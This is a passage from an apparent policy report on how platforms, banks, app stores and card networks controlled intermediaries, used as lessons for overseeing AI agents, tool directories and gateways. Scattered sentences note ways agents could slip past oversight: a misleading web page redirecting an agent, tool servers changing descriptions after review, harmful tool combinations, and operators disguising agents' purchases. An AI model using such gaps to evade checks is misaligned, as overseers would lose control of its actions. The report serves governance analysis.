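The FTC (2019), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers before giving them access and only required them to accept its terms. It also alleged that Facebook's enforcement of those terms often depended on whether it was making money from the developer. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop sharing data about users' friends, but gave existing apps another year. The FTC alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018.

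The FTC's investigation began after the scandal broke in 2018 and took 16 months, according to New America's *FTC Announces Historic, Yet Insufficient, Settlement with Facebook for Privacy Violations* (2019). Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, a little over a month of its 2018 revenue, and to follow a 20-year order. An outside assessor must test Facebook's privacy programme every two years without relying mainly on management's statements. Facebook must also report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it. The order dates from 27 April 2020, according to the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*. That was more than six years after the quiz launched and five years after Facebook's promised deadline for cutting off existing apps.

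The dispute continues. The FTC later alleged that Meta, as Facebook's parent is now called, had not fully complied, partly because the assessor had found gaps in the programme. In April 2026 Meta was still asking a court to stop the agency from reopening the case (MLex, 2026, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*). The Canadian privacy commissioner's lawsuit over the same data sharing took six years to reach the Supreme Court of Canada (Swift, 2026, *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court*). The court heard the case in March 2026 and had not ruled by early September.

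Facebook ended up with more control over outside developers. The FTC's order requires it to remove any developer who does not certify compliance with its policies or cannot justify a need for particular data. By acting on one company, the FTC could change the terms for every app on the platform. That gave it a great deal of leverage for oversight, but the change came too late for people whose data had already left Facebook.

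Twitter and Reddit closed their APIs for commercial reasons. In January 2023 Twitter cut off Tweetbot and Twitterrific, two independent apps for reading and posting tweets, and then banned apps that substitute for its own. It ended free access soon afterwards. Under the new basic plan, developers paid $100 a month to read 10,000 posts, or one cent per post. Plans for large customers reportedly started at $42,000 a month.

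Academic researchers who had studied the platform through free access also lost that access. In December 2025, nearly three years later, the European Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A company that closes its API to competitors can therefore also shut out outside auditors, unless the law gives auditors their own right of access.

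Reddit announced in 2023 that it would charge heavy users of its API $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, a popular independent app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, so its developer would have owed roughly $20 million a year. Thousands of Reddit communities went private in protest. Reddit exempted some apps for people with disabilities but kept its price, and Apollo closed on 30 June. Reddit has since sold Google and OpenAI access to its posts.

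The platforms won these disputes easily because the apps could not get the same content elsewhere. Apollo had no other source for Reddit's conversations, so Reddit's price rise was enough to put it out of business.

### Plaid and the banks

Plaid, which links ChatGPT to users' bank accounts, was founded in 2013. Early on, it often used screen scraping, which means logging in to a bank's website with the customer's password and copying the data. A browser agent like Comet does something similar. Many large banks have since moved Plaid to APIs, where the customer logs in at the bank and Plaid receives a token.

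In January 2020 the card network Visa agreed to buy Plaid for $5.3 billion, about 53 times Plaid's 2019 revenue. That November, the US Justice Department sued to block the purchase. By then Plaid connected to 200 million accounts at 11,000 US banks and was planning a service that would let customers pay shops directly from those accounts. According to the complaint, Visa's chief executive called the purchase an "insurance policy" and feared that Plaid could cost Visa's US debit business $300 million to $500 million by 2024. The larger figure is about 2% of Visa's revenue of $23 billion. Visa (2020) replied that Plaid was not a payments company and so did not compete with it.

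Visa and Plaid dropped the deal in January 2021, before the trial set for that June, so no court decided who was right (Justice Department, *Visa and Plaid Abandon Merger After Antitrust Division's Suit to Block*). Visa's willingness to pay so much suggests that a broker can be worth more to a large company that fears it than it could earn on its own. Plaid might well have lost its independence if the government had not intervened.

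Plaid still depended on the banks. In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, told Plaid and similar firms that it would start charging for data, and Plaid agreed to pay that September. JPMorgan had found that customers making transactions accounted for only 13% of the data requests it received, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The figure supports the bank's complaint about the cost of running the system, but the other 87% were not necessarily useless. A budgeting app that checks for a low balance overnight, for example, is doing what its user wants.

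Wells Fargo and PNC have also told Trustly, another data firm, to stop screen scraping their customers' accounts, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*. A bank that moves these firms onto its API can see who is asking for data, limit what they get, and charge them.

US law has not settled whether banks may charge for sharing customer data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives customers a right to electronic information about their financial products, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finish the detailed rule until October 2024. The rule would have required banks to share the data free with the customer and any third party the customer authorised, according to Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB's Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*. Two banking associations and a Kentucky bank sued at once, according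 to American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*. A federal court then barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsidered it, so the first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026).

Under new leadership, the bureau first planned an interim rule that would have skipped public comment, but it reportedly switched to the full procedure (Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*). In August 2026 it sent a new proposal for White House review, usually one of the last steps before publication for comment (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026)). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026) reported that the bureau was moving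 to lift the ban on fees. The largest banks can still set much of the price of using the right, which Congress created sixteen years ago. Experts in Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) predicted that either the banks or the financial-technology firms would sue, depending on the details.

### The UK's licensed intermediaries

The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* describes a debate over whether customer demand or regulation should drive open banking, the practice of letting customers share bank data with other firms. The UK chose regulation, and in 2017 its competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build and pay for a common set of APIs, which opened in January 2018. Payment rules that took effect the same month required banks to give licensed intermediaries access. Banks cannot charge these firms for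 basic access.

An intermediary must be registered or authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority before it can use the open banking APIs. The authority can inspect an intermediary's controls, and if it withdraws permission, banks have grounds to refuse that intermediary's requests. No single company controls access, because the regulator decides who may enter, banks must answer valid requests, and several intermediaries compete to make them. More than 10 million people and small businesses were using open banking by mid-2024.

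The UK rules do more to protect access than to keep the firms that use it independent. After its deal to buy Plaid fell through, Visa bought Tink, a Swedish firm in the same business that also operated in the UK, for €1.8 billion. Access is also not always free, since banks can charge when a customer lets a business collect regular payments of varying amounts. An agent paying household bills would need this kind of permission.

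American banks distinguish more sharply between reading account data and making payments. JPMorgan lets Plaid read account data for a fee, but said in October 2026 that it would not let outside AI agents move money or pay bills from customers' accounts. Other major banks are also moving to block agents, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. If these refusals last, Plaid's history may be a good guide to agents that read data but not to agents that spend money.

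### API management firms and Twilio

Many companies manage their APIs with software from another firm, which checks who is calling, limits the number of requests and keeps logs. Google bought one of the leading suppliers, Apigee, in 2016 for about $625 million. Salesforce bought another, MuleSoft, in 2018 for $6.5 billion, about 22 times MuleSoft's revenue the year before.

Both products survived and still connect to rivals' software. Apigee's customers can process requests on their own machines but need a Google Cloud account to manage the system, so Apigee belongs with the cloud providers under the rule set out earlier. MuleSoft counts as independent because customers can use it without Salesforce's other products. As with Portkey's agent gateway, MuleSoft's change of owner did not by itself tie it to a model or a cloud.

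The companies that bought API management firms gained less power than one might expect from the prices they paid. A bank that uses Apigee still decides which outside programs may call its API, and Google supplies the software that enforces that decision. API management firms mostly work for the service that receives the call, while an agent broker such as Arcade works for the company whose agent makes it. The broker is more vulnerable because the service can refuse its calls.

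Twilio, which lets programs send text messages and make phone calls, is a better comparison for a broker. It went public in 2016, remained independent and had revenue of $4.46 billion in 2024. A developer who wants to send texts in 50 countries can connect to Twilio once instead of negotiating with phone companies in each. But Twilio has to pay those companies, and it keeps only about half of its revenue after direct costs. Large customers can also bargain. In 2017 Twilio told investors that Uber, then 12% of its revenue, was moving some of its messages elsewhere, and its share price fell by about a quarter.

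Phone companies eventually used firms like Twilio to help control business texting. Since 2023, US carriers have blocked business texts sent from ordinary phone numbers unless the sender has registered, and Twilio collects its customers' registrations. A carrier that receives a fraudulent text can then trace it to a registered business. Chan and colleagues want this kind of attribution for agents. It spread in texting because carriers could refuse unregistered messages. Registration also gave Twilio's customers another reason to pay for help.

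### Email, an open standard with concentrated hosting

Any organisation can run its own email server and exchange messages with everyone else's. Each internet domain, such as example.com, publishes a record naming the server that receives its mail. The domain's owner can switch providers by changing that record, without changing any email addresses. Email is therefore a strong test of whether an open standard like MCP will keep hosting spread across many providers.

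Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, identified who ran the mail servers of popular domains. A server's name in the public record can be misleading (mailhost.gsipartners.com was Google's), so they also checked the servers' security certificates and greetings. Their method was right for at least 97% of domains in samples they tested. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* has newer figures for more domains but relies on the names in the public records.

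| | Liu and colleagues | Berezin |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | 93,538 that stayed popular throughout | About 659,000 of the most popular million |
| Google | 26.2% in 2017, 28.5% in 2021 | 21.8% in July 2026 |
| Microsoft | 7.9% in 2017, 10.8% in 2021 | 16.8% in July 2026 |
| Own server | 11.7% in 2017, 7.9% in 2021 | 44.6% in 2016, 22.4% in July 2026 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the samples differ and Berezin's method can count a Google server with a customer's name on it as the customer's own. Comparing them would suggest that self-hosting almost tripled after 2021, which is surely wrong. Each study is more reliable for the trend within its own data, and both found self-hosting in decline. In Liu and colleagues' data, Google and Microsoft together gained about 1.3 percentage points a year.

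Convenience explains much of this centralization. *Centralization is about Control, not Protocols* (2021) argues that people prefer using a service to running a system themselves, and that the companies running services gain from economies of scale. Berezin adds that new independent servers have trouble getting their mail accepted by filters designed around the two largest email providers.

Even so, Google and Microsoft do not have the whole market. Berezin's market-share figures give a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 0.08, far below the 0.28 for the servers outside Smithery in Sohail's small sample of MCP hosts. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* counted 30 million domain zones and found about three-quarters of email hosting outside the two companies, mostly with local web hosts and registrars. But counting domains understates the two companies' importance, because a bakery's domain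 counts as much as the domain of a bank with 50,000 mailboxes.

Google and Microsoft host only 38.6% of domains, but if domains exchanged mail at random, they would host the sender or the recipient of about 62% of messages. (The chance that they host neither is 0.614 × 0.614, or about 38%.) An agent's action similarly involves both the company running the agent and the destination service, so an overseer who can question both kinds of company can reach more actions than either market share suggests.

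Independent checkpoints have done well in email. Proofpoint and Mimecast filter incoming mail for spam and fraud, then pass it to the customer's email provider, often Google or Microsoft. Liu and colleagues found that both companies were among the five most common providers for popular domains and that their shares were growing. Security firms were also prominent among US government domains. Private-equity firms have since bought both companies, so neither belongs to a large email host. Proofpoint and Mimecast closely resemble agent gateways, since customers pay them to inspect traffic that another company carries.

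The largest hosts also set rules for everyone who writes to their users. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring companies that send mail in bulk to publish a DMARC record, which specifies what receiving servers should do with a message that fails a check on its sender. More domains now publish a record, but Berezin found that only 46.9% of those that do use it to request that all failing messages be quarantined or rejected. The most common record requests no action, which Google and Yahoo's rule allowed. A rule that every agent must carry an identifier could fail in the same way if services never check the identifier.

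### Which intermediaries survived

Apollo depended on one platform, while Twilio and Plaid connected customers to hundreds or thousands of separate organisations. An intermediary with that many connections is valuable because replacing it means rebuilding them. It also loses little if one organisation refuses access, unless a few organisations hold most of the customers. Plaid could lose a small rural bank without much trouble, but it had to reach an agreement with JPMorgan.

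Agent brokers therefore have better prospects in office software, where a company may use hundreds of services, than in shopping, where Amazon's refusal alone removes much of what a customer wants. They will also do better if they take on ongoing work such as filtering, registration or compliance.

Law mattered most where an intermediary threatened the company it depended on or the company that wanted to buy it. The UK's access rules stopped banks from refusing or charging licensed firms, and the US antitrust suit stopped Visa from buying Plaid. Competition alone would not have produced either result. Agent brokers currently have no general right of access like the one UK intermediaries have.

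### Where agents differ from earlier software

Closing an API used to stop most outside apps, because scraping a website was slow and broke whenever the page changed. Agents can read an unfamiliar page and work out which button to press, so if a service sharply raised its API prices, some agents would use its website instead. The service would have to block agents there too to get the control that Reddit got just by raising its API prices.

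Ordinary apps are also easier to approve in advance than agents. A budgeting app does much the same thing until its developer releases a new version, so a reviewer can learn a good deal by testing it. An agent with the same permissions may do something new whenever its user asks for it or a web page misleads it. The kind of certification the FTC imposed on Facebook's developers would therefore reveal less about agents, and an overseer would need more evidence from the API calls they actually make.

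Companies that supply AI models have no close counterpart in these histories. Plaid's customers were mostly apps that each did one job, and few could have replaced it. OpenAI uses Plaid to reach bank accounts, but it also runs the agent and deals directly with the user. OpenAI could negotiate with the largest banks itself and leave Plaid with the small ones. Twilio's experience with Uber suggests that a large customer can weaken a broker without leaving completely.

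## What happened in app stores

Apple and Google decide which software most phones will run, which gives them more power over other companies' programs than Facebook or Reddit had. OpenAI has a smaller version of this power, because it chooses which plugins people see in ChatGPT.

### How a store controls an app

A small firm that wants to sell a budgeting app for the iPhone first enrols with Apple under its legal name and pays $99 a year. It then signs the app with a private key. The signature shows who made the app and that no one has altered it since. An iPhone will not run an app without a valid signature.

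Next, the firm submits the app for review. Apple's software and staff check whether the app works, matches its description, and follows rules on privacy, payments and content. Apple also reviews every new version. On the phone, the operating system blocks the app from reading other apps' data and requires the user's permission before the app can read contacts or location. If the firm sells a subscription inside the app, Apple has traditionally handled the payment and kept 15% to 30%.

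Apple can later remove the app from the store. This stops new downloads and updates, but people who already have the app keep it. Google's store works much the same way, except that Android users can also install apps from websites and other stores.

### What the review figures measure

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* counts 9,100,620 submissions for the year, or about 25,000 a day. Apple rejected 2,093,244 of them (23%) and later approved 387,087 of those. In 2024 it rejected 25% of a smaller number of submissions, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. Most of the 2025 rejections involved Apple's performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes and unfinished features. Only about 7% involved its safety rules. Review is therefore mostly quality control, and the number of rejections is a poor measure of how many dangerous apps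 Apple stopped.

Apple also removed 166,899 apps that were already in the store, including 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 for being outdated. Developers appealed 26,305 removals and got 423 apps restored, a success rate of 1.6%. Apple says the rate is low because most of these apps were fraudulent or illegal. That may be true, but Apple decides the appeals itself, and the rate would also be low if it rarely admitted mistakes.

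Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps from its store in 2025 and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. In 2024, it blocked 2.36 million apps and banned 158,000 accounts, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google argues that the numbers fell because its defences now discourage people from submitting bad apps. They would also fall if its filter missed more of those apps, so an auditor would need to know how many harmful apps got through.

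### Why phones got two stores and personal computers did not

Apple's app store, which opened in 2008, became dominant because Apple allowed no other ordinary way to put an app on an iPhone. Google allowed other stores on Android, but most phones came with Google's store already installed and warned users who tried to install apps from elsewhere. Customers came to trust the two stores, and developers went where the customers were. In December 2023, a US jury found that Google had also broken competition law to keep rivals out, partly through deals with phone makers and game developers.

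People had been installing programs from disks and websites for decades before Microsoft opened a Windows store in 2012. Microsoft could not require customers to use its store without cutting them off from software they already used. As a result, no one could remove a program from every Windows computer by giving an order to one store. Malicious programs also spread more easily, and independent companies built a large business selling antivirus software.

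Steam, a store for computer games, became powerful without controlling the computers it runs on. It takes up to 30% of each sale, and players stay partly because it holds the games they have already bought. But developers can still sell games from their own websites. Minecraft became one of the best-selling games in history that way.

OpenAI's Dots resemble phones because one company supplies the app, the computer the agent runs on and the list of connections. A coding agent on a programmer's own machine is more like a personal computer, since the programmer can usually add any MCP server by entering its address. Control like Apple's is therefore more likely for consumers' agents than for programmers' agents.

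### Governments using the stores

Governments can get an app removed from a whole country's iPhones by writing to Apple. In 2025 Apple removed 2,045 apps because governments demanded it, including 1,213 in Russia, 335 in Vietnam and 196 in mainland China. The Russian total was 7 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024, according to Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025* (2026). Russia's targets have included VPN apps, which people use to get around state blocks on websites.

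The counts include both censorship and ordinary regulation. China led the list in 2024 with 1,307 removals, but 1,131 of these were games without the required licence, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. Apple removes an app only in the country that demands the removal. An iPhone owner there usually has no other way to install the app, whereas an Android owner may be able to download it from a website. Apple's control over the device makes removal orders effective, whether their purpose is safety or censorship.

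The United States used app stores against TikTok. A law of April 2024 gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell its US business. After that date, the law barred app stores from distributing or updating TikTok and hosting companies from supporting it. The ban on hosting made it harder for people to switch to TikTok's website. Violators faced fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million US users, so one company's fine could in theory have reached $850 billion.

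Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores as the law's deadline arrived. TikTok also went offline, but its hosts resumed service within a day because Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to punish them. The stores waited for written assurances from the Justice Department, and Apple restored ByteDance's 39 apps on 13 February. In the meantime, people who already had TikTok could use it but got no updates. Trump postponed enforcement several more times, so ByteDance did not hand over control of the US business until January 2026, a year after the deadline.

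Several states have since given app stores a continuing duty to check users' ages. The Texas law requires a store to put each user in one of four age bands and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in it. According to FPF's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), the store passes the age band and the consent to the app's developer, who must use them. One check can therefore serve every app on the phone.

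A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025 because it probably violated free speech. In June 2026 an appeals court let Texas enforce the law during the appeal and indicated that the state was likely to win (Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026)). The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks the case, lists no ruling since then.

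The other state laws have later start dates, as *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) and Loeb & Loeb (2025) report:

| State | Start | Who can enforce it | Court challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | In effect since 28 May 2026 | Attorney general; consumers in some cases | Appeal pending |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | Trade group sued in October 2026 |
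| California | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | None as of spring 2026 |
| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Private lawsuits only | Trade group withdrew in April 2026 |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | Attorney general | None as of spring 2026 |

The CCIA, a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, challenged Utah's law in court. The state's legislature ended the challenge by taking enforcement away from the attorney general, which left the group with no state official to sue. CCIA (2026) objects that Alabama's law would make adults as well as teenagers prove their age before using an app.

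Alabama's attorney general is accepting comments until 8 January on how app stores should check ages. The law requiring these checks takes effect a week earlier, so Apple and Google may have to start without final rules. Everett (2026) reports in *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* that Meta, X and Snap supported the law, while Apple and Google opposed it. Requiring stores to check ages saves Meta from doing it. Companies that sell agents have a similar incentive, so a model developer might welcome strict rules for gateways, while a gateway company might prefer rules for model developers.

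The age laws also have gaps. Apple at first applied the Texas requirements only to new accounts, according to PPC Land (2026), so they did not immediately reach teenagers who already had accounts. Teenagers can also open many of the same services in a browser, where the store's checks don't apply.

### Attempts to loosen control

In 2020 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, added its own payment option to the game to avoid Apple's and Google's 30% fees. Both companies removed Fortnite from their stores, and Epic sued them. In the Apple case, a judge rejected most of Epic's claims in 2021 but ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying.

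Apple complied in January 2024 but charged most developers 27% of those outside purchases. On a $10 purchase, a developer would owe Apple $2.70 instead of $3 but pay a card processor about 30 cents, saving nothing. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned the fee. Fortnite returned to American iPhones after almost five years away, according to TechSpot's *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court*. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but allowed Apple to seek a smaller fee.

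The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027. The justices will consider whether a court can punish a company for violating an order's "spirit" when the order does not mention the conduct at issue (Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026)). The 2021 order did not mention fees. A regulator that orders an AI company to open its agents to outside tools could avoid this dispute by capping charges in the order itself.

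Epic won much more from Google. In October 2024 a judge ordered Google to distribute rival app stores inside its own, and Google's appeals failed (Fortune, 2025). The companies then negotiated a settlement. In March 2026 Google announced more payment options and a programme for registering other stores (Help Net Security's *Google changes Play Store policies after settling Epic Games dispute*). It also planned to cut its fee on in-app purchases to 20% (MMOHuts' *Google drops Play Store cut on in-app purchases to 20%*). The companies withdrew the settlement in July, and Google confirmed it would start distributing rival stores the following week (Ars Technica's *Third-party app stores coming to Google Play next week*, 2026).

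Google lost more heavily than Apple, even though Android had always been more open than the iPhone. Google needed agreements with other companies to hold off rival stores, and those agreements became evidence against it. Apple had never allowed rival stores, so it needed no such agreements. An AI company that accepts only tools it has approved from the start may therefore face less legal risk under American law than one that opens its agents to everyone and restricts access later.

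The European Union passed a law, the Digital Markets Act, rather than leave the matter to lawsuits. The act sets rules for the largest technology platforms, and since March 2024 it has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple still checks every app for malware, but it does not control the content of apps in other stores. In February 2025 a store called AltStore PAL began offering a pornography app that Apple would not have allowed in its own store.

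The new stores have stayed small. Epic reported 29 million installations of its mobile store worldwide by the end of 2024, short of its goal of 100 million. Setapp Mobile, another early entrant, closed in February 2026 and blamed Apple's complicated terms. Those terms included a charge of €0.50 a year for each installation above the first million, so a free app with 2 million users could owe €500,000 a year without earning anything. Apple said in 2025 that it would replace the charge with a percentage of sales.

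Small obstacles also mattered. Epic found that about 65% of the people who started installing its store on an iPhone gave up. Apple shortened the process in 2025, without any change in the law, and the figure fell to about 25%. A regulator that wants people to have a real choice of agent tools would need to test the installation screens as well as read the company's terms.

Lower fees have mostly benefited developers so far. The consultancy Analysis Group found that after Apple cut its commissions in the EU, developers kept prices the same or raised them for about nine in ten products. Apple paid for the study and had an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible because developers had no obligation to pass on the savings.

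The EU's experience is weak evidence about safety, because few people use the new stores and Apple still checks their apps. There is better evidence from Android, where Google's scanner found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google's store in 2025. This figure doesn't measure the risk per installation, and Google benefits when people distrust other sources, but it is large enough to suggest that people lose some protection when they install apps from outside the store.

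Google and Apple have responded by doing more checks on the phone itself. Google can automatically block the installation of an app from a browser or messaging app if the app asks for a permission that fraudsters often abuse. In 2025 it blocked 266 million such installation attempts, involving 872,000 different apps. Apple blocked 2.9 million attempts in a single month to install or open apps from unapproved sources, according to Security Affairs' *Apple Blocks Over 2 Million Apps in 2025 Fraud Crackdown*. Google is also extending its identity checks to developers who distribute apps outside its store. Courts and regulators have weakened the stores' control over distribution, but Google and Apple still decide what runs on their operating systems.

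### Which powers would carry over to agents' tools

Epic's dispute with Apple began after Apple's reviewers missed the payment option in a version of Fortnite that they approved. Epic then switched the option on from its own servers. An MCP server often runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can even more easily change what a tool does, or the description that the agent reads, without submitting anything to a directory.

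An agent can also cause harm with tools that have not changed, because it decides how to use them only while it runs. Reviewers might find nothing wrong with a tool that edits supplier records or one that pays invoices, yet an agent with both could redirect a payment. Reviewers could not test every combination in advance, because the 177,436 tools that Stein collected form almost 16 billion pairs.

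The stores' other powers vary in how well they would work for a directory of agent tools:

| Power | Use in a directory of agent tools |
|---|---|
| Checking the developer's identity | Works well, and gives investigators someone to contact |
| Signing | Protects tools installed on the user's machine; for a remote server, proves only who runs it |
| Review before release | Catches broken or openly malicious tools; misses later changes and harmful combinations |
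| Permissions | Work well if the harness or gateway checks each call |
| Payment rules | Work only if the directory handles the payment |
| Removal | Works only if the agent's application refuses unlisted tools |

Of the powers app stores have, removal would weaken the most in a directory of agent tools. When Apple removes an app, the decision is effective because the iPhone blocks most other sources of apps. If Smithery removed a server from its directory, an agent that already had the server's address could often keep using it. A company's gateway could block the server, and so could OpenAI within ChatGPT. An order to a directory would therefore achieve much less than an order to the companies that run the harnesses and gateways, unless those companies agreed to follow the directory's decisions.

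Directories could still do more, and even basic checks would help, given how many invalid listings Guo and colleagues found. A directory could refuse to list servers that require a login before inspectors can see their tools. It could then compare each tool's description with the approved version every day, and warn gateways to stop using the tool if the description changed. This would not reveal a hidden change in the server's code. To find one, someone would have to examine the tool calls.

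## What happened in payments, and who carries agents' purchases

Apple reviews every app in its store, but Visa and Mastercard never examine most of the shops that accept their cards. They leave that work to banks and charge the banks when those checks fail.

### How the networks govern shops through banks

Suppose a customer buys a $25 phone charger from an online shop. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) lists five parties to such a payment: the customer, the customer's bank (which issued the card), the card network, the shop's bank and the shop. The shop sends the card number and the price to its own bank, which uses the network to ask the customer's bank for approval. The customer's bank considers the amount, the available credit, the shop's country and a four-digit code for the shop's type of business. If it approves, it sets the money aside, and the banks usually settle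 the payment about a day later.

If a customer disputes a charge and the shop has disappeared, the shop's bank has to cover the loss. Banks therefore screen shops before giving them an account, and many refuse risky businesses such as online pharmacies. Banks that accept them commonly hold back 10% of sales for 90 to 180 days. A pharmacy selling $1 million of pills a month could have about $600,000 held back, and it may lose that money if it breaks the rules.

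The network's contract is with the banks, which have to pass its rules on to shops. Mastercard (2025) reserves the sole right to interpret and enforce those rules. Under its general schedule, fines for breaches that threaten the payment system start at up to $25,000 and rise to $100,000 for a fourth violation within a year. The penalty for handling illegal or "brand-damaging" sales is $200,000 for each shop involved. A bank that can prove the sales began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice may pay $2,500 a day instead. Mastercard can also choose an outside auditor to examine the bank at the bank's expense, or expel it from the network. A bank can ask a Mastercard executive to review a fine, for a fee of up to $500, and the executive's decision is final.

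The card networks require everyone who accepts, stores, processes or transmits card data to meet a common security standard called PCI DSS, according to DECTA's *How Visa and Mastercard Ensure Compliance for Acquirers and Issuers*. The largest shops generally need a yearly assessment by a qualified assessor, while small ones can usually assess themselves with a questionnaire. If card data leaks, Visa can charge the banks involved for the investigation and for breaking the rules, according to Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026).

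The networks can also change the rules for everyone at once. Since 24 July 2026, a shop's bank has had three days to open an investigation when the shop meets Mastercard's criteria for a possible scam, according to Equifax's *Beyond Compliance*. If the bank confirms the scam, it must immediately stop the shop from taking Mastercard payments. Lawmakers could hardly have imposed such a deadline in so many countries at the same time.

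### Whether pressure on a few banks works

The best evidence comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. Between August and October 2010, they gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam and worked out which sales operations the websites belonged to. They then bought medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and a card issuer helped them identify the bank that received each payment.

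The researchers obtained bank details for 76 purchases, which had gone through only 13 banks. Three of these banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The sellers could choose among thousands of companies to host their websites, and a new web address could cost less than a dollar, but finding a new bank took days or weeks. Many sellers changed banks in the four months after the study, but the researchers found only one bank that was not already on their list.

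The 95% figure is partly inferred, because the researchers could not buy from every website. They assumed that all sites belonging to one operation used the same bank, and their repeat purchases almost always confirmed this.

*Click Trajectories* showed that the sellers depended on a few banks, but not what would happen if the sellers' accounts were closed. McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that paper, could test this because brand owners had begun making test purchases themselves. A brand owner would report the seller to Visa, which traced the seller's bank and told it to act. The researchers tried to place 676 orders with 40 pharmacy and software operations over two years, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account stopped appearing within 30 days.

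The researchers then checked what happened to their next order from the same operation. For comparison, they did the same with accounts that had gone out of use without a known complaint:

| | Accounts | Next order used the same bank | Next order used a different bank | No later order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
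| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. But they did not visibly put pharmacies out of business, since orders permanently failed slightly less often after a complaint than without one. Among software sellers, permanent failures were twice as common after a complaint, though this rests on 6 accounts out of 16. Some orders may also have failed because sellers recognised the researchers and refused to serve them.

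Messages between the software sellers are more convincing evidence. One operation told its partners in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member soon reported that all such operations had closed. A bank that several of them used collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons, which probably made things worse for the sellers. McCoy and colleagues attribute the campaign's success to its thoroughness, as one large software company went after every seller and complained again each time a seller found a new account.

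Among the sellers who survived, two software operations stopped selling the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for further complaints, and pharmacies began to replace brand-name drugs with generic versions. Others tried to identify test purchasers by telephoning customers or asking for identity documents, but they lost real customers as well. One partner of a pharmacy that demanded photo identification complained that only about 10% of orders were still going through. By 2016, dishonest payment companies were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers, according to McCoy (2016).

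Many sellers also lied about their business. In 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy payments carried correct business codes. After Visa classed those codes as high-risk, the share with a false code rose to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Operators could respond to special rules for agents in the same way, by disguising agents' purchases as their users' own.

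### The US law on internet gambling

The United States wrote this approach into law in 2006 with the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act. The act barred gambling businesses from knowingly accepting payments for unlawful online bets, and required regulators to make payment companies identify and block those payments. It also protected payment companies from lawsuits by customers whose payments they blocked under the rules. Banks had a simple way to block gambling payments because gambling has its own business code. Levchenko and colleagues cited this blocking as a precedent for refusing payments to spammers' banks.

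The law immediately affected the companies with the most to lose. PartyGaming, a poker company listed in London, stopped serving Americans and lost more than half its market value in a day. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and took over many of those customers. In April 2011, prosecutors charged their founders with disguising bets as purchases of jewellery, golf balls and other goods from invented shops. The payment rules had moved much of the business from cautious companies to bolder ones, and only criminal charges drove the bolder companies out.

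Governments still use payment companies to reach businesses they can't easily act against directly. Lucy (2026), in *Payment processors targeted in Florida gambling lawsuit*, reports that a Florida casino case named five payment companies as defendants. In September the FTC reached a $12 million settlement with the payment processor Humboldt and barred it from serving high-risk merchants, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Blocks Humboldt From High-Risk Merchants in $12 Million Settlement* (2026).

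### What lawful businesses have lost

Stefan Savage, one of the researchers behind both spam studies, told Krebs on Security that this kind of action "doesn't require a judge". That makes it fast, but it also means a business can lose its income before anyone has shown that it broke the law.

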